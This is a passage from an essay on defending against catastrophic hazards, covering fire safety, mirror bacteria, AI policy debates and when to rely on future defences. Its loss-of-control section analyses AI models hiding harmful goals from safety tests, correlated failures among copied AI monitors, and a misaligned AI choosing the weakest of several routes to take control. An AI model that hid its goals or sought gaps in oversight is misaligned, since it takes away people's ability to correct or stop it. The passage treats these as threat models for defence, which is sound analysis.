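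Fire shows how large such a response can be. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen observes that people manage fire with fire-resistant materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades, rather than by making matches safe. This is an encouraging example of defence against a hazard anyone can create, but people had thousands of years of fires to learn from.

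Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a camera and a microphone and AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack. It would mainly make an attack less likely, and would do little for the victims of one that succeeded. He acknowledges that it could also help a despotic government stay in power. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation isn't fixed, and that totalitarian rule may increase it. If so, surveillance could strengthen both the defence and the hazard. He would rather map possible technologies so that people could identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them.

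### Mirror life

Mirror life is a proposed technology that might be a black ball. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of building block. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. No mirror organism exists, and none could evolve from existing life.

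In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The group included researchers who had long hoped to make them, and most of its members had at first doubted that the risk was serious. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems depend on the handedness of molecules to recognise and fight bacteria, so mirror bacteria could evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Many of the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them either. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

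Adamala and colleagues considered countermeasures, including new antibiotics and resistant crops, and judged them very unlikely to be sufficient. They concluded that these could protect against only a fraction of the potential harm. The main obstacle is delivering them widely enough. Doctors might treat some patients, but nobody could protect wild plants and animals across the world's ecosystems while the bacteria spread and evolved.

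In the formula for the invented drug, e might be high while c stayed close to zero for most of the living things exposed. Suppose an infection would kill 1 billion people directly and another billion through lost harvests. A drug that prevented 85.5% of the direct deaths would cut those to 145 million, but the total would still be 1.145 billion. The drug would reduce the overall toll by 43%, half its effect on direct deaths. A cheaper or more effective drug would not help much, because most of the remaining deaths would come from lost harvests, which it can't prevent.

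Scientists might design mirror bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, but accidents, evolution or deliberate misuse could defeat these safeguards. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend against creating even supposedly contained mirror organisms, unless there is compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They support research on detection and on countermeasures that might give limited or local protection. They also want most research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these may be useful as medicines.

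The warning has since attracted wide support. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that it is, but adds that mirror life is proving difficult to prevent. Glass signed the original warning, so he is not an independent judge of it. The same is true of David Relman, who said in a 2025 lecture that widespread mirror bacteria could lead to extinctions and change food chains, as reported in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) says that some scientists are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, says that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to 30 years.

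Nobody can confirm the worst predictions without creating the hazard, and being unable to rule them out does not establish how likely they are. Still, the argument is much more specific than a general fear of new technology. It is made up of claims about which defences would fail and why, so biologists can check each step using ordinary organisms and individual molecules.

Defences may well improve over the next 30 years, but an assessor would need a reason to expect one that could work across whole ecosystems. Until such a defence exists, the most important defender capability is preventing anyone from making mirror life. Society would lose little by not creating it, because Adamala and colleagues found limited benefits and other ways to obtain most of them. Forgoing advanced AI would be a far greater loss, since AI is already useful in medicine, science and defence itself.

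### Loss of control

Nielsen treats loss of control as one kind of black ball. In such a case, AI systems would act against human intentions, and people could not correct or stop them. Toner excluded this danger from her argument for adaptation, and there are good reasons to treat it separately.

An AI system can learn to evade the defences against it, even before it is released. Suppose developers build 100 models, of which ten have hidden harmful goals, and a safety test catches eight of the ten. If developers discard those eight, two of the remaining 92 models are dangerous, or about 2%. If they instead retrain the eight until they pass, and the retraining only teaches the models to hide their goals, all 100 models pass. Then 10% of them are dangerous, the same share as with no test, even though the test initially caught 80% of the dangerous models.

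Defenders may also depend on the same kind of AI that they are defending against, so the fault that creates the hazard can also disable part of the defence. Suppose three AI monitors watch a system, and each has a 10% chance of missing an attempt to escape control. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If all three are copies of one model, and that model has a 5% chance of a flaw that makes every copy miss the attempt, the chance rises to about 5.1%. Adding 100 more copies would not bring it below 5%.

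The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so defender capability can fall.

A first failure may also leave nobody able to learn from it. Airlines learned from crashes, and Nielsen notes that deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. They could learn from that mistake, but physicists had also calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and if they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to learn from it.

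Loss of control might come with warnings. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it soon might act before it was strong enough, and people could then study the failed attempt. But a more patient system might wait until it could succeed, and defences that stopped a weak system might not stop a stronger one.

A common reply is that the world will contain many AI systems, most of them aligned, and that these could defend people against a few misaligned ones. Police forces work in roughly this way, since they do not need every citizen to be honest, only enough honest officers with enough resources. Aligned systems would have advantages, including legal access to money, computing power and help from governments. They could find software flaws, watch networks and check one another's work.

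For this to work, most of the systems must be aligned, and their faults must be different enough that they don't all fail together. The defenders must be about as capable as the attackers, or have enough extra resources to compensate. People must also have deployed them in the right places beforehand and given them permission to act. A misaligned system can ignore the laws that stop a law-abiding defender from breaking into a stranger's computer to remove an intruder.

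Even a large majority of aligned systems may not be enough if a single successful attack can decide the outcome. Suppose a misaligned system has five ways to take control. Each of the first four has three independent layers of defence, and the fifth has only one. Every layer fails 10% of the time, so an attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time against any of the first four and 10% of the time against the fifth. A system that knows this will choose the fifth, so adding more aligned systems to guard the other four would make almost no difference. This is a reason to look for the weakest defence first, but it doesn't prove that defence must fail.

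### Resilience or restriction

A 2026 exchange about AI policy concerned whether ordinary defences can cope with dangers nobody has seen. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI is affecting jobs slowly, as a "normal" technology would. But he argued that its dangers are abnormal, because AI can develop abilities that even its developers did not expect. He thought this could justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

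Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that extraordinary interventions can be justified but need much stronger reasons than ordinary ones. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer to invest in resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

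The main historical example is internet worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another and caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and distributing patches more effectively. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws are a similar case. They could search on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools and better access to the software they were testing.

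Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. For a time, worms upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to endanger poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids, and say that programmes such as Project Glasswing are not enough. For biological attacks, they recommend measures such as screening DNA orders better and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

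Like Toner, they argue that restrictions on AI would have to become steadily more intrusive to keep working. They add that if governments relied on restrictions and neglected resilience, one discovery that made training cheaper could leave everyone exposed.

The history of worms is a good guide to some dangers and a poor guide to others:

| | Internet worms | Engineered pandemic | Loss of control |
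|---|---|---|---|
| Can people recover and learn from the first event? | Yes | Probably, after many deaths | Perhaps not |
| Do defenders benefit from the attacker's tools? | Yes, they can test their own software | Partly, since designing a vaccine does not deliver it | Only if they can trust their own AI |
| How quickly can a fix reach people? | Days to months | Months or longer | Unknown |

The comparison with computer worms is strong for AI-assisted cybercrime. Worms are a better example than floods or earthquakes because their writers were intelligent opponents who adapted. But the worst worms left the telephone system, the hospitals and the programmers in place, and companies could rebuild a damaged computer from a backup, which nobody can do for an ecosystem or a dead patient. The automated tools also had no goals of their own, so their history provides little evidence about AI systems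 that try to get around their users.

Kapoor and Narayanan limit their argument to misuse, where they have a good answer to Thompson's point about unpredictability. A hospital with spare beds, backup power and offline records is better prepared for many emergencies, including some that nobody has predicted. Thompson's point is stronger against defences that work only against a particular danger, such as a stockpile of smallpox vaccine, which is no use against an unrelated virus.

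Restricting mirror life is more promising than building resilience to it, which is not the case for AI models that people can already copy. Making mirror life would take large investments and major scientific advances, so funders and governments would have many chances to stop it. Once it had spread, resilience would probably fail.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many other organisations to work together, and that the US government is not known for doing this well. That is a reason both to reform government and not to count on resilience that nobody has built yet.

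### When to rely on a future defence

People who want to accept a hazard now often expect a defence to arrive later. The invented laboratory technique from the discussion of timing shows when this is a good reason. Its expected toll is 6,000 lives a year before the drug is in use and 870 a year afterwards. Suppose the technique also saves 3,000 lives a year through better medicines. The government can permit it now or wait for the drug. The results over ten years are:

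| Decision | Drug arrives after three years | Drug never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Permit the technique now | 5,910 lives saved overall | 30,000 lives lost overall |
| Wait for the drug | 14,910 lives saved overall | No lives saved or lost |

Waiting is better whether or not the drug arrives. In each of the first three years, the technique saves 3,000 lives and is expected to cause 6,000 deaths. An official who looked only at the top left figure would still approve it, because it saves more lives than it takes over the decade, but all of that gain comes after the drug arrives.

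If the government is free to wait, the prospect of a future defence is not a reason to accept the hazard today. Until that defence exists, the benefits have to outweigh the risk with only the defences available at the time. A technique that saved 7,000 lives a year would pass this test immediately, and one that saved 500 would fail it even with the drug.

The rule assumes that waiting does not delay the defence, but sometimes defenders need the hazard to prepare for it. Software companies could not have used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws if Anthropic had never built it. This is a good argument for giving defenders controlled access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access. The argument doesn't apply to mirror life, since Adamala and colleagues say that none of the research they propose on detection and countermeasures would require building mirror bacteria.

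Waiting may also achieve little if someone else will create the hazard anyway. If a rival is certain to publish the technique next month, a government that refuses to permit it avoids only one month of risk. But every developer can make this argument about every other developer, so it should be supported by evidence of what rivals will do. The argument also gives developers a reason to agree to wait together, which could make waiting worthwhile for all.

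Defenders should start preparing before the danger is obvious. Bostrom points out that countries can take decades to negotiate an agreement, but they could need protection within hours or days of a vulnerability's discovery. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as better outbreak monitoring and air filters. A government can sensibly pay for these before it is sure they will be needed.

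The case for waiting is strongest when nobody can undo the decision. If the drug programme fails, a government can try to ban the technique again, but it can't make people forget how to use it. Publishing an AI model's parameters is also irreversible, because the company can't recall other people's copies. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can usually withdraw it if a promised defence doesn't arrive, provided it still controls the model.
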